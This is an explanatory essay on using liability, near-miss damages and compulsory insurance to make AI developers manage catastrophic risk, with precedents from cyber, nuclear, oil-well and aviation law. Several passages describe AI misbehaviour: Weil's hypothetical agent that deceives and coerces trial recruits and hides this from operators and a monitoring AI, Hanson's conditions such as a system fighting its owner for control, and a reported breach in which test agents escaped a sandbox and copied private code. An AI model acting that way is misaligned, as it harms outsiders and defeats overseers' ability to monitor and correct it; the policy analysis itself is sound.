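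In early December, it was still unclear what the remaining families would receive. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October didn't explain how the company would treat the lawsuits, and the company's announcement of the auction result doesn't mention them. The court had yet to approve the sales, and a hearing was due on December 7 and 8.

Selling the business free of old claims may not hurt victims, because a buyer who inherited the lawsuits would bid less, leaving less money to share. But the new owner keeps running the chatbot and owes nothing for past harm, and both founders had returned to Google long before the bankruptcy.

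### Charging for near misses

Since a court can't collect after a catastrophe, it would have to make the company pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control of it. In the scenario Hanson describes, many things must go wrong together, so he argues that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, in which the system is caught hiding its plans, or breaks free but can't do much damage. A company that worked hard to avoid the near misses would also make the disaster less likely.

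Hanson would make AI companies strictly liable for certain harms and set the damages *D* by a formula:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose the amounts *M* (more than 0) and *F* (more than 1). *N* counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
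- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from somebody else

If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3, an accident that does $1 million of harm would cost the company these amounts:

| Conditions met | Damages |
|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million |
| 2 | $18 million |
| 4 | $162 million |
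| 6 | $1.5 billion |
| 8 | $13.1 billion |

*M* makes a close call expensive even when it hurts almost nobody. Hanson would also require companies to carry insurance so that they could pay the damages.

Hanson worries less about such disasters than many people do, and he offers the formula as a compromise. The rule costs companies little if the eight conditions seldom occur together, and gives them a strong reason to be careful if they often do. He reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, thought the rule might help if governments enforced it worldwide.

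Weil has the same aim but told Filan that the formula looks fairly arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight, and many of them are matters of degree. For example, a court would have to decide whether a partly self-improving system counts as self-improving. Weil would instead charge the company according to the size of the risk it took.

### The clinical trial

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the people in charge and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

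The accident shows that the system would lie to its operators to achieve its goal. In this case the goal was to complete one trial, but the people who deployed it probably couldn't have been sure that its goals would be so modest. A system that kept up the deception until it had more power might have done far more harm.

Suppose 100 victims each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would add that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million per victim.

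This sum is right only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If there was a 10% chance of one, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion to make the expected payment equal that cost. Weil told Filan that courts should spread the cost of the large risk over the smaller accidents that companies can pay for, which implies bigger awards when those accidents are rarer.

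Suppose the flaw that gives the $100 billion developer a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm also has a 20% chance of causing a small accident first, and that the $500 million precaution would prevent both. If courts charged $5 billion for the small accident, the developer's expected payment would be $1 billion, twice the cost of the precaution. The developer could pay the full $5 billion, so it would have reason to take the precaution, and would do so.

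If the small accident had only a 1% chance, the charge would have to be $100 billion, which is everything the developer has. If the chance were below 1%, the company couldn't be made to bear the full risk. In general, if the catastrophe would cost ten times what the company is worth, charges for near misses can cover the full risk only if near misses are at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe. A smaller charge would still give the company a reason to take some precautions, but not every precaution society would want.

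This requirement is hard to meet for the worst outcomes. Weil described to Filan a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that has an expected cost of $80 billion, more than the $50 billion the company expects to gain. For a court to charge a company worth $100 billion for this whole risk, near misses would have to occur 80% of the time.

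### If no near miss comes first

Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if companies and their insurers can be confident that no near miss will happen. He gives two partial replies. The scheme needs only a high probability of at least one near miss before the catastrophe, not thousands of them. And if a law sets out the damages in advance, companies may prevent near misses to avoid paying.

The second reply explains how the scheme could succeed without any lawsuits, but it doesn't answer the objection, because managers who don't expect a near miss won't expect to pay damages. Much therefore depends on how dangerous systems fail. Weil thinks some will show that they are dangerous early, because they have narrow goals, care only about the near future, or try to seize power before they are able to. Filan worried about more capable systems, which might either behave well or do something terrible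 without getting caught. Weil accepted that this was a real uncertainty and that such cases would need other policies.

### Fixing only the small failures

A company might also prevent the near misses without reducing the large risk. Suppose the company in the clinical trial could spend $20 million on a filter that stops the system from lying to recruits, or $500 million on retraining the system to remove its tendency to deceive people. The filter would prevent the lawsuit, so the company buys it. The system's tendency to deceive is unchanged, and people are now less likely to discover it in time.

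Weil told Filan that this worries him. He would award the most punitive damages for accidents that companies would prevent by taking steps that also reduce the larger risk. If retraining were the only practical way to stop the lies, the award should be high. If a filter would be enough, the award should be lower, and courts should look for another kind of accident to attach the charge to. The principle is right, but there may be no such accident. The jury would also have to estimate the size of the larger risk and how much one fix reduces both risks.

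Near-miss damages could also encourage concealment. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that ordinary negligence law already rewards companies for not investigating, and near-miss damages would add to that reward. Anthropic searched its own logs after the Hugging Face breach, but a company that could owe $2 billion for each case it found would hesitate to look. The scheme would therefore have to require companies to keep records and report incidents, with penalties for hiding them.

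### What a jury would have to estimate

Nobody can measure a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Experts disagree enormously about the dangers of AI, and each side in a lawsuit would hire experts who supported its case. Weil calls this a "formidable" problem, but points out that a regulator has to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury would have seen how the system failed.

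He is right that a jury would know more, but a regulator can often manage with a much rougher estimate. To decide whether a $10 million test is worthwhile, the regulator only needs to know whether it would prevent more than $10 million of expected harm. A jury has to choose a sum, and if it mistook a 0.2% chance for a 2% chance, the award would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion.

Weil also told Filan that juries needn't be accurate as long as their mistakes aren't biased in one direction. A company responds to the award it expects, so errors in individual cases can cancel out. This reply is weaker when probabilities are very small, because the errors may not cancel. Suppose the true chance is 0.2% and the correct award is $2 billion, but half of all juries put the chance ten times too low and the other half put it ten times too high. The awards would be $200 million and $20 billion, averaging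 about $10 billion, which is five times too much. If the company had only $1 billion, it would pay $200 million half the time and $1 billion the other half, averaging $600 million, which is much too little.

A formula could make awards more predictable. Weil would welcome one if researchers could find quantities that track the risk well and are easier to estimate, and a legislature could then require juries to use it. He doesn't think researchers can find such quantities yet.

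### Two hundred to one

American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the company in the clinical trial may have shown neither. Many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way for society to condemn bad behaviour, so imposing $2 billion on a company that was merely unlucky or a little careless seems unfair to them. Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that the purpose should be to correct weak incentives, but courts have not followed their advice. Weil told Filan that he doesn't expect judges to follow his either.

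State legislatures could allow punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends wider use of punitive damages for catastrophic risks that companies can't insure. But no legislature can change the constitutional limits. In 2003 the Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation was much above single digits. Weil's calculation for the clinical trial requires a ratio of 200 to 1. A ratio of nine to one would allow $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the amount he calculates.

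Weil notes that some precedents support high ratios of punitive damages to actual loss. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage if it had succeeded. Near-miss liability rests on similar reasoning. But in 2007 the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit, and that would include nearly all the victims of the catastrophe Weil describes.

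Weil thinks a statute would help because it would give companies fair warning, one of the Court's concerns. This is a good argument, but the Court also considers whether the award is proportionate to the harm. A legislature might do better to make the near-miss charge a fine paid to the government. The usual ratios for punitive damages wouldn't apply directly, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. A fine would also avoid giving each victim 200 times what they lost. Hanson, too, came to think that a much wider group should receive part of the money.

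### Were the incidents of 2026 near misses?

When Weil proposed the scheme in 2024, he had to invent an example, the clinical trial. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies. The Hugging Face breach resembles his example because in both, AI ignored limits on its task in order to complete it, and outsiders suffered limited harm.

The breach would also be a good test of Hanson's formula. The agents acted on their own, could do a wide range of tasks and copied private code, so at least three of the eight conditions seem to apply. Two more are debatable. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alarm, which might count as negligent monitoring, and escaping from a sandbox might count as fighting for control. Suppose the victims lost $4 million (an invented figure), with *M* at $1 million and *F* at 3 as before. The damages would be $135 million if three conditions were met and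 $1.2 billion if five were, so Weil's complaint about matters of degree is a serious one.

Under Weil's scheme, a jury would ask how likely a catastrophe was when OpenAI decided to run the test. OpenAI could argue that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, so the breach is weak evidence about the products it sells. The victims could reply that OpenAI had relied on the sandbox, which failed, and that the same failure could have let out a more dangerous model. On that argument, the breach was a near miss, because better containment and a quicker response to alarms would reduce the risk of both a breach like this one and a catastrophe.

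So near misses do happen, at least with today's systems, which partly answers the objection that none will come before a catastrophe. It is still unclear whether systems that are better at hiding what they do would produce them too.

The scheme also works only if somebody sues for damages, and the nonprofit's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach doesn't seek any. Large punitive damages might bring more claims. A lawyer would probably take the Australian fitness class case if a court could add even $100,000 for what the accident revealed about the agent. Awards like that would bring more near misses to light, but would also attract some weak claims from people hoping for a windfall.

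### Making shareholders or rivals pay

Another approach is to find more money to pay for the catastrophe itself. Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders liable for what their company can't pay, in proportion to their shares. If the developer worth $100 billion did $1 trillion of harm, its shareholders would owe the remaining $900 billion, so somebody with $1,000 of shares would owe $9,000. The risk would then cost the shareholders $900 million on average, on top of the company's own $100 million, so they would want the company to spend the $500 million.

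If shareholders had to pay the damages that the company couldn't, courts would have trouble collecting from millions of them in many countries, and wealthy investors could sell their shares to people with too little money to pay. The rule would also be hard on investors such as Amazon and Google, whose shares in Anthropic carry no votes. They would probably demand a say in the company's decisions or sell their shares, and either would change who controls the company.

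Rival developers could instead have to pay the excess. Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), one of several market-based proposals that Trout cites, is about sharing the residual liability, the part that the responsible company can't pay. Suppose our developer has four rivals worth $200 billion each. After a $1 trillion disaster, it would pay its $100 billion, and the rivals would owe up to $800 billion between them.

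The developer's incentive to take the precaution wouldn't change, since it would still lose no more than $100 billion. But the risk would now cost its rivals $800 million on average, so they could profitably pay the whole $500 million for the precaution. Five companies that know each other well can bargain as Coase described. They could also inspect one another, share safety research and refuse to work with a company that skimped on safety.

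The rivals would need a way to check that the developer had taken the precaution, and a developer might exaggerate its recklessness to get them to pay. Careful companies would resent covering for careless ones. Competition law might prevent the arrangement, because an agreement among rivals to slow down a competitor can look like a cartel. The rivals' market value is also no safer than the developer's, because a disaster large enough to trigger the shared liability would probably turn customers and investors against the whole industry just when the victims needed its money.

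## Can insurers make AI companies safer?

An insurer that covers a company's accidents has its own reason to prevent them. As part of its normal business, it can inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse coverage. But an insured company has less reason to be careful because the insurer pays for its losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it, an outcome Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

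### Premiums, deductibles and audits

Take the AI agent that has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage, or 4% after $2 million of testing. Suppose its developer is strictly liable and buys insurance at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout. The table shows the developer's total cost, in millions of dollars, under three kinds of policy.

| Policy | Cost without testing | Cost with testing |
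|---|---|---|
| Covers everything, and the insurer can't see whether the developer tests | 10 | 12 |
| Leaves the first $40 million of damage to the developer, and the insurer can't see whether it tests | 6.4 | 6 |
| Covers everything, and the premium depends on an audit | 10 | 6 |

Under the first policy, testing costs the developer $2 million and saves it nothing, so it doesn't test. The insurer expects this and charges a $10 million premium. The second policy has a deductible, a part of each loss that the developer pays itself. Testing lowers the developer's expected share of the damage from $4 million to $1.6 million, so testing is worth the $2 million. Under the third policy, passing the audit cuts the premium from $10 million to $4 million, so the developer tests.

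Even the better policies only get this developer to do what it would have done without insurance. Insurance can improve on liability only where there is another problem. For example, if the developer had just $20 million to lose, it would skip the testing and wouldn't choose to buy full cover. A law requiring it to buy the third policy would give it a reason to test.

Insurers can also require specific precautions. Many cyber insurers won't cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. Trout suggests that insurers could require AI companies to defend against prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in text that a model will read.

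Car insurers have done the most to reduce the risks they insure. They pay for crash tests, and they lobbied for the law that made airbags compulsory in new American cars. Some offer discounts to drivers who let them monitor their driving. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that safer drivers tended to accept this offer, and then became 30% safer still. Insurers have a reason to prevent accidents because, once they have sold a policy, they keep the money they save by preventing a claim.

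Insurance has also failed to reduce harm in many cases. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly coached them on how to avoid being sued, and have done much less to make workplaces fairer.

### Which problems an insurer could correct

Trout first asks why a company takes too little care. Customers already punish a company for many of the accidents that hurt them, so insurers can improve safety most where a rare disaster would hurt outsiders.

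The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that companies can't pay for the worst harm they might do. Trout was surprised to conclude that this isn't the main problem in AI. Commercial insurers would cover a single company for about $20 billion at most, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay that much themselves, though several startups probably couldn't when Trout was writing in 2025. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run their companies very differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, but more or less admits that this is a guess.

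The race between developers gives an insurer more opportunities to make them safer. An insurer doesn't care which of its clients wins, so it can hold all of them to the same minimum standard. It can also pay for research that no developer would fund alone. For example, the $100 million test for deception would save five developers $200 million in total. If one insurer covered all five, and the savings came from fewer claims, the insurer could afford to develop the test.

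Insurers may also judge rare disasters more soberly than the optimistic companies that are keenest to release AI systems. Managers may expect to leave before anything goes wrong, but a premium makes the company pay part of the cost of a future disaster this year.

Regulators also make insurers plan for bad years. In the European Union, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving a year's foreseeable losses, so it should fail only about once in 200 years. The rule doesn't require insurers to be able to survive rarer catastrophes, such as one with a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year.

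### When an insurer will make the effort

People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies above about $100 million, while small clients get standard terms. An insurer that has sold a lot of cover against a catastrophe can't wait for claims to show how dangerous its clients are, so it has to study them beforehand.

Competition can reduce insurers' efforts to make their clients safer. If one insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium and take the business. A monopoly insurer doesn't have this problem, and a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders, avoids it to the extent that they stay. A mutual's policyholders also benefit directly from fewer accidents, have less to gain by hiding problems from it, and can put pressure on a careless member. Most well-known cases of insurers successfully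 acting as regulators involve mutuals. Even sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses.

Insurers' incentives also depend on the liability rule. Insurers save money when their clients do less harm, but also when victims can't prove that the clients were at fault. Strict liability weakens the second incentive because victims don't have to prove fault. Under negligence, a monopoly insurer might oppose a better safety test. Once one developer used the test, courts could start to expect it from all the others, and the insurer would have to pay when a developer that hadn't used it caused harm.

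Insurers can't manage some risks well, whatever the rules. Asbestos made people ill decades after they breathed it in. By then some of the companies responsible no longer existed, so higher premiums could not make them act more safely. Insurers have also done badly with dangers they hadn't thought about. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government stepped in. In the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers, who plan for epidemics, coped fairly well, while insurers who covered businesses for lost income had heavy losses. An insurer could prepare for an AI-assisted biological attack, because experts have warned about one for years, but it would be as unprepared as anyone for a kind of accident nobody has imagined.

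### What cyber insurers did and didn't do

The closest precedent is insurance against hacking, which also deals with software that changes quickly. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurance will do little to make AI safer, based on the record of cyber insurers. Trout sets out several of their points, though he disagrees with much of their argument.

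Cyber insurers have trouble telling a well-defended company from a badly defended one. They base premiums mainly on things they can easily check, such as a company's size and industry. A company that improves its security in ways the insurer can't see gets no discount, as in the first row of the table. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more trouble comparing AI developers, because hardly anyone outside the AI industry has the expertise.

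They also found that insurers help clients reduce their liability in ways that make future harm more likely, by hiring lawyers who hide damning information after an attack. For example, if the lawyers keep investigators from writing down what went wrong, victims have less evidence, but the company's engineers also learn less.

Trout responds by citing the industry's financial results. In 2017, two cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and then fell back. Trout concludes that insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well overall.

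This evidence is weaker than it looks. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies, so that loss wouldn't appear in cyber insurance figures. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers also limit their losses by excluding many catastrophes. Most importantly, an insurer can make a profit without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff have the better argument on the question of care.

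But Trout makes the good point that even a crude premium, if it grows with the size of a company's operations, raises the cost of releasing a dangerous product widely, much as strict liability does. That could still help if competition is pushing developers to release too much too soon.

### The nuclear pool

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for compulsory insurance. In the industry's early days, no insurer would cover a power plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress required plant owners to buy private insurance, promised public money for damage beyond what that insurance covered, and capped the owners' total liability. Congress later replaced most of the public money with a pool funded by the owners, partly because a government guarantee gave owners less reason to be careful.

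Since 2024, each nuclear plant site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor. With about 95 reactors, the pool could raise roughly $15 billion. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide what to do about victims who had not been compensated.

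The pool resembles Friedman's plan to make AI developers pay for each other's disasters, except that it caps payments. It gives plant owners a similar reason to watch each other.

American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some of the insurance that nuclear plants must carry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases each plant's premium partly on an engineering score. This is much closer to real supervision than what most cyber insurers do. It is hard to know how many accidents its work has prevented, because a federal regulator inspects the same plants and the operators have policed each other since the Three Mile Island accident.

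Weil thinks it would be a mistake to copy the nuclear industry's liability cap for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so rules can provide most of the protection even if liability is limited, though he adds that these rules have almost entirely stifled the industry's growth. Nobody knows what rules would make a very capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to face the full cost of a catastrophe, either directly or through an insurer. In his view, the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

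For the $100 billion developer with a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, a ceiling of $15 billion would cut the developer's expected loss from $100 million to $15 million. Trout accepts that a ceiling weakens incentives, but thinks a high one would weaken them only slightly, because companies and insurers probably wouldn't take much more care if they could owe more. A ceiling would also make insurance cheaper. Weil's objection is strongest for the richest developers, since a $15 billion ceiling wouldn't change how much a startup worth $5 billion could lose.

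### A narrow mandate for frontier AI

Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes. Each would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover. The policies couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which insurers normally refuse to cover. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. A developer couldn't insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

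A broader law might do much less. If every company that built or used AI had to buy $100 million of cover against all kinds of harm, insurers would sell thousands of similar policies, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and wait to see what claims came in. Google and Microsoft would probably insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that would have little reason to question their parent companies' decisions.

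No insurer is likely to voluntarily offer the cover Trout wants. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Probably no insurer would sell cover far above $500 million.

The government would therefore have to help create an insurer. Trout suggests encouraging the developers to form a mutual, which could borrow their engineers and return any surplus to them. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to set up a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Either way, a single insurer would cover the whole frontier industry, with the large policies and specialised staff that seem to work best.

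Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could benefit from a law that made more companies buy insurance, though it did not fund the research.

The proposal's largest weakness is that $2 billion is small compared with the harm from the disasters it is meant to prevent. The $500 million precaution, for example, would remove a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion of harm. An insurer with $2 billion at stake expects to lose only $2 million from that risk, so it wouldn't cut the premium by more than about $2 million in return for the precaution, and it has no financial reason to require the precaution either. Raising the limit to $20 billion would increase the discount to about $20 million, which is still far less than the precaution costs.

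Trout claims only that insurers could guarantee a minimum level of safety, but even that could be valuable, because some useful precautions are easy to take. An insurer might have required OpenAI to stop any hacking test as soon as its monitoring tool raised an alarm. This would have delayed OpenAI briefly in June and might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July. An insurer would also have had good reason to ask why the company's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

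The government could also use private supervision as an excuse not to build its own expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously but points out that insurers sometimes test a safety measure before governments require it, as they did with airbags. Lawmakers would still need people who understood the technology well enough to decide which risks the insurance policies had to cover.

### Cover that rises with danger

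Weil would make the amount of compulsory insurance depend on what a model can do. A developer releasing a model that could seriously help a terrorist would need much more cover than one releasing a program that writes advertisements. The developer would have to persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough to cover at a price the developer could afford. If no insurer agreed, the developer could ask investors for enough capital to cover the risk itself, but if they refused too, it couldn't release the model.

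Trout would forbid developers from insuring themselves, because a company that pays its own claims gets no outside supervision. Weil cares more about the company having its own money at stake. According to Trout, Weil would prefer insurance to start paying only after the developer's assets had run out. A developer worth $100 billion would then lose everything before its insurer paid anything. This avoids moral hazard, but the insurer would have little reason to worry about disasters that cost less than $100 billion.

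Weil's plan charges companies for danger before anyone gets hurt, which ordinary liability can't do. Someone would also have to measure dangerous capabilities and decide how much cover each one requires. Weil admits this makes the plan partly regulation. If the required amount exceeded the $20 billion or so that insurers can provide, only a developer with very rich and confident investors could release the model.

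He also describes the requirement as applying when a company deploys a system, which would be too late to cover accidents during internal tests, like the Hugging Face breach. To cover those, the law would have to require insurance before a developer began testing a dangerous model that had access to computers.

### Insurers in 2026

For now, insurers are moving away from covering AI. Trout wrote in 2025 that insurance brokers expected companies' existing policies to pay for most of the small AI accidents that had happened so far. Few of those policies mentioned AI, but courts usually interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers can avoid such claims by explicitly excluding AI.

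ISO, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, has produced three exclusions that remove generative AI risks from a business's general liability cover (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only the last of these, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a business's products or finished work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. In July, it was too early to know how many insurers would adopt them.

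These exclusions could make some large companies more careful by removing the moral hazard that insurance creates, since they would have to pay for their own AI accidents. But a small business might face a claim it couldn't pay, leaving the victim with nothing, or it might decide not to use AI at all.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, worries about that last effect. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026) proposes four policies to build a strong American market for AI insurance. Allen wants insurance to speed up the use of AI, which is a different goal from Trout's. Cheap, widely available insurance would help businesses adopt AI, but more adoption could mean more accidents unless insurers also checked how those businesses used it.

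Some insurers have begun to sell policies that expressly cover AI, but this coverage would have to grow enormously to pay for a catastrophe. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that its policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" that a catastrophic AI incident could cause (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company also warned that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover such an incident. By Trout's figures, all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so one $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it.

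Companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue if they leave one out, so listing a risk doesn't mean the company expects it to happen. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller bill than a worst-case disaster would bring. Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit, so it could have to reimburse them for harm they pay for first.

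According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the filing also questions whether insurers have the necessary expertise, as Schwarcz and Wolff did. It also warns that extra safety testing could affect Anthropic's competitive position. An insurer that covered every frontier developer could reduce that problem by requiring the same tests of them all.

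## Has liability made other industries safer?

Economists can't assign liability rules to companies at random, but they can compare how companies behave when a court or legislature changes the rules for some and not for others in the same business. These studies show that companies respond to liability. Whether anyone is safer as a result depends partly on what victims could have done to protect themselves and partly on how easily the company can avoid paying.

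### Shielding parent companies

In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it easier for companies to avoid paying for their subsidiaries' pollution. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even sites that closed long ago. A cleanup costs $43 million on average and can bankrupt the subsidiary responsible. Courts had disagreed about when the parent company must then pay. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to, while others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Court rejected the broader tests. After the ruling, a parent owed cleanup costs only if it had abused the corporate form or had operated the polluting site itself.

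Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. About half the plants were in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection from liability, and the rest were in regions where parents already had it. After the ruling, plants with newly protected parents increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5–9% compared with the others. The increase was about 17% for plants whose parents were listed on the stock market.

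The ruling is a likely cause because plants with no parent company, which gained nothing from it, didn't pollute more. Releases into air and water, which Superfund enforcement mostly ignored, didn't rise significantly either. The newly protected plants didn't produce more or hire more people, but they cut back by 15–17% on changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution, such as modifying equipment. In the accident model's terms, the companies took less care but kept their level of activity the same.

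The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with poor credit, and from parents that were close to financial distress or already facing cleanup costs. The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Pollution also rose more where top executives stood to gain more from swings in the share price. Akey and Appel urge caution about these patterns because the plants they compared were less alike within the smaller groups.

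The study's main weakness is that companies report their own releases, although they can be fined for false reports. It also measures pounds of chemicals rather than illness, and nearly 85% of the records show no release into the ground. A separate law regulated waste at working plants throughout the period, so the study estimates the effect of adding liability to existing regulation. Liability might have a larger effect in an industry with no such rules.

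### Moving the danger elsewhere

A large company can also avoid liability by handing dangerous work to a small, separate firm. When the danger takes years to make people ill, as with some chemicals, the small firm may have almost no money, or may have closed, by the time its workers get sick. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied such dangers in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* and linked the tougher liability rules of the early 1970s to a substantial change in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries. They concluded that companies may often have been splitting off their dangerous work.

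The evidence is indirect, because people start small companies for many reasons and a count of new firms can't show that any of them took over a hazardous task from a larger one. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares states' own versions of the Superfund law and reaches a more reassuring conclusion, that strict liability made accidental releases of pollution rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in the riskier processes because they had less to lose, but their number didn't necessarily grow. The reduction in releases appears only when the analysis adjusts for the possibility that states adopted strict liability because they had a pollution problem, so the finding depends on that adjustment being right.

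Both studies could be correct. Strict liability might make companies with plenty of assets more careful while some of the worst hazards end up with firms that couldn't pay. Other companies have responded to liability by getting bigger. *Growing Out of Trouble?* examines companies that faced new liability because scientists had discovered that a chemical their workers handled could cause cancer. These companies, especially those with weak finances, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, which wouldn't have made any of the workers safer.

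### Making small drillers carry insurance

If companies take too little care because they can't pay for the harm they cause, the obvious remedy is to require them to carry insurance. Texas tried this with oil and gas producers. Small firms run many American wells, often only one or a few each, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. A firm that size can take the profits from a well, then go bankrupt when the well leaks. The American Economic Association explains that a 2001 Texas law required producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets would cover. Insurers based each premium on the company's finances and safety record.

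Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms substantially improved their environmental performance and produced less. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good. This closely matches the theory that premiums reflecting expected harm should drive out activity that is profitable only when someone else pays for the damage.

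The Texas evidence is better support for compulsory insurance than the record of cyber insurers, because it measures damage rather than insurers' profits. But Texas was unusually easy for insurers because it had many wells and a long history of accidents, so they could tell careful operators from careless ones and estimate fairly well what a leak would cost. The improvement may also have come partly from bad operators leaving. That would be good for Texas, where others could take over their wells, but it would be much more disruptive in an industry with only five or six leading companies.

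### Pilots who can't sue

In 1994 Congress ended product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft over any plane more than 18 years old. Until then, people could sue over any aircraft a company had ever built, and some of the planes in use dated from the 1930s. The law immediately removed the right to sue over about 65% of the fleet. Government auditors reported that lawsuits against typical manufacturers fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

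Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, saw that this law made it possible to separate two effects that are usually very hard to tell apart. When the law makes manufacturers pay less, they may take less care while their customers take more, and accident figures mix the two effects together. But a plane's design doesn't change when it turns 18. If accidents become rarer at that age, after allowing for normal ageing, the reason should be a change in how people use the plane.

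Accidents became rarer. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives the published estimate of the fall as about 13.6%, down from 38% in a rough first calculation. Owners flew the exempt planes less, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. People took fewer chances once they or their families could no longer sue, which may seem odd given that they already risked dying in a crash. But the effect was modest and came largely from less flying, which meant that some people missed trips they would have enjoyed or needed.

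The result doesn't mean that liability makes products more dangerous overall. Helland and Tabarrok deliberately hold fixed how carefully manufacturers build their planes, so they can't say whether a company that expects no lawsuits after 18 years builds planes that are less safe after that age. Their accident data end in 2003, and planes built after the law passed didn't turn 18 until at least 2012.

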